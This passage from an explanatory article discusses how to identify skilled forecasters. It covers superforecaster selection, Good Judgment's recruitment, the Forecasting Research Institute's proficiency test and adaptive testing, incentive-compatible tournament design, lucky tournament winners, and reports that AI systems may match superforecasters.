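Organisers can get part of this gain without turning anyone away, by giving accurate people more weight. A simple average of the larger crowd's team forecasts scored 0.228. The 0.203 in the table came from a formula that, among other adjustments, gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of a typical one. But a simple average of the superforecasters' team forecasts scored 0.166, and random pairs of their teams, with only 24 to 28 people per pair, averaged about 0.176.

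Selection may not explain the whole 21%. The superforecasters had practised for at least one earlier season, while 62% of the other forecasters were new. The superforecasters also answered more than 70% of the questions on average. Teamwork can't explain the gap in the markets, though, because everyone there traded alone.

The 2% cut-off suited the size of the project's tournament, and Atanasov and colleagues think that promoting the top 5% instead would probably do little harm. They couldn't test this, because the people just below the cut-off never worked in elite teams. If they are right, a quick method that finds roughly the right group would be good enough.

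The choice between a tournament and a market also affects how easily organisers can spot talent. Among people who never became superforecasters, the correlation between one season's rankings and the next season's was 0.38 for those entering probabilities, but only 0.20 for traders. One large bet can determine a trader's ranking for the season. Even so, top traders who later joined elite teams did about as well there as people promoted from tournaments, though the comparison included only 21 newly promoted traders and could easily have missed a modest difference.

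### Good Judgment's recruitment

Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, sells forecasts by professional Superforecasters, a name it has trademarked. Its *Careers* page says the company chooses them "based on measured performance, regardless of background data". The company also says that top performers on Good Judgment Open can compete to become professionals.

A commenter on Bayesian's question *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, on the prediction site Manifold, quoted more detailed instructions from Good Judgment. The company recruits each autumn from people who have forecast on at least 100 Good Judgment Open questions, over any number of years. It looks at many measures, but most closely at the average accuracy score per closed question. It also considers how well people explain their forecasts and work with others. People who consistently beat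 the crowd can enter the selection process, and those who pass a three-month probation become Superforecasters.

The site's accuracy score already counts people's earlier forecasts, but because it is an average over closed questions, it leaves out candidates' forecasts on open ones. If full accuracy scoring uses those forecasts, it could help the company notice promising people before they have forecast on 100 closed questions.

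There appears to be no public record of Good Judgment using full accuracy scoring. The "many metrics" in its instructions could include the method, but the company doesn't list them.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tests

Karger and Tetlock, two of the three researchers who proposed full accuracy scoring, are affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting. The conference record for their paper lists a grant from Open Philanthropy to the institute, but there appears to be no public record that the institute uses the method.

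The institute has also worked on a faster way to screen people, the one-hour Forecasting Proficiency Test. It combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. One kind of task measures how well people revise a probability when they get new evidence. For example, suppose a bag is equally likely to contain 70% red chips or 30% red chips, and someone draws a red chip, puts it back and draws another red one. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is now

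0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%.

Other tasks test whether people can continue a series of numbers, read graphs, or see that a 1-in-10 chance is better than a 9-in-100 chance.

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot study for this work. The researchers recruited 170 people on Facebook and gave them a screening survey followed by three weekly surveys. Two of these contained reasoning tests, and the third asked for forecasts on 15 questions about economics, politics and entertainment. The answers were numbers, such as the future value of an economic statistic, and people gave a range of estimates to show their uncertainty. The researchers then compared test results with forecasting accuracy. A second study used the same approach with more than 1,000 people.

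*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the institute's research paper on the test of the same name, reports that test scores explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy. This figure measures how well the scores predict differences between people, not the share of forecasts that are right. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, higher than the 0.74 between people's accuracy on one half of their Good Judgment Project questions and their accuracy on the other half. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because the project mostly asked whether events would happen, and numerical answers can show more about how far off a forecaster was.

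Other published figures for the test are lower, at more than 60% for the whole test and roughly 40% for the reasoning tasks alone. The hour also doesn't include the wait for the forecasting questions to resolve, which can take a month or more, so an organiser who needs an answer the same day can use only the reasoning tasks.

The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters from earlier tournaments. That share seems high, given that the project promoted only 2% of its field. The test-takers may have been unusually good, or the test's questions may not separate the best forecasters from the good ones. Part of the superforecasters' advantage may also come from updating their forecasts and working in teams, which a one-hour test can't measure.

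Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. Suppose the same proportion applies in a field of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are of superforecaster standard. An organiser who invited only the top 250 to a tournament would keep about 13 of the 20 and lose about seven. About 5% of the entrants would be highly skilled, instead of 2%, and full accuracy scoring could then help to find them.

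### Choosing the next test

Merkle and colleagues shorten the screening by choosing each person's next reasoning test according to their earlier results. They first give all the tests to a large group, then fit an item response model like the one described earlier. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the model for scores between those limits is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ)),

where θ is the person's skill, β is how easy the test is and α is how strongly it separates skilled people from unskilled ones.

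Suppose α is 1, and β is 2 for an easy test and −2 for a hard one. An average person, with a θ of 0, should score 0.88 on the easy test and 0.12 on the hard one. A very skilled person, with a θ of 2, should score 0.98 on the easy test and 0.50 on the hard one. Their scores therefore differ by 0.38 on the hard test but only 0.10 on the easy one. The easy test is better for telling an average person from a very weak one.

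After each test, the procedure updates its estimate of the person's skill and picks the remaining test that gives the most information about people at that level. An organiser can stop early with weak candidates and spend more time on strong ones. In a second, independent dataset, scores on the selected tests were closely related to forecasting accuracy.

The model reduces several abilities to one number, which the researchers accept is a simplification. It also treats the best score in the original group as the maximum, so anyone who does better doesn't get full credit. This is a drawback for organisers looking for exceptional people.

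### Gambling for a top place

As in the football tournaments described earlier, contestants who want a top place can gain by misreporting their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. The first forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, so they see a 20% chance of winning. If the first forecaster reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.045.

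Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. He modelled both the games and the entries that rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a competition picks its winner without any randomness, honesty can't always be strictly better than every other strategy. This applies to any fixed ranking, including one based on full accuracy scoring. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters, the first one's chance of winning is

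1/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2,

where S₁ and S₂ are their scores, calculated as 1 − (p − y)² so that higher is better. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by being honest and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

These odds are so close to even that the result of a single lottery is weak evidence of skill. For a tournament, the researchers propose holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins. People still have an incentive to be honest, as long as learning about one event wouldn't change their beliefs about the others.

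But "enough" can mean thousands of questions. Forecaster A from the first section, who knows that each event has a 70% chance, would have only a 52% chance of winning each lottery against B. A's expected lead in lotteries won would take about 2,500 questions to reach two standard errors, whereas A's expected lead in the ordinary Brier score would take 84. An organiser trying to find talent quickly could instead pay everyone according to their own score, although that attracts less publicity than one big prize and means making many small payments.

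### Lucky winners

Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a large tournament may not be one of its best forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In head-to-head contests, someone with 10-point errors beat someone with 15-point errors 78% of the time. But the tournament winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

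The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, and so got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants varied more, and a few happened to err mostly towards the actual outcomes. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets an average score of exactly 0.50. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has a worse expected average, 0.52, but over 100 questions the standard deviation of that average is about 0.02. They therefore have about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If 20 such people enter the tournament, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of them will.

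The effect is weaker when nobody is close to perfect. With typical errors of 15 to 45 points, the more accurate contestants were more likely to win, although many winners were still not among the very best. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes, so lucky outliers are probably less common. The superforecasters' lasting success as a group also suggests that luck matters less in practice.

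Organisers can reduce the role of luck by promoting a group instead of a single winner and by testing people again on new questions, as Good Judgment does with its probation. Proxy scores could help more directly when the crowd's forecast is good. If the crowd says 50% in the example above, the perfect forecaster gets a proxy score of 0 and everyone who says 40% or 60% gets 0.02, so luck can't put them ahead of the perfect forecaster.

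### Competition from AI

Organisations have less reason to search for skilled people if AI can forecast as well as they can. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison because the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It also said the AI systems might have been copying market prices, although Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters saw market prices too.
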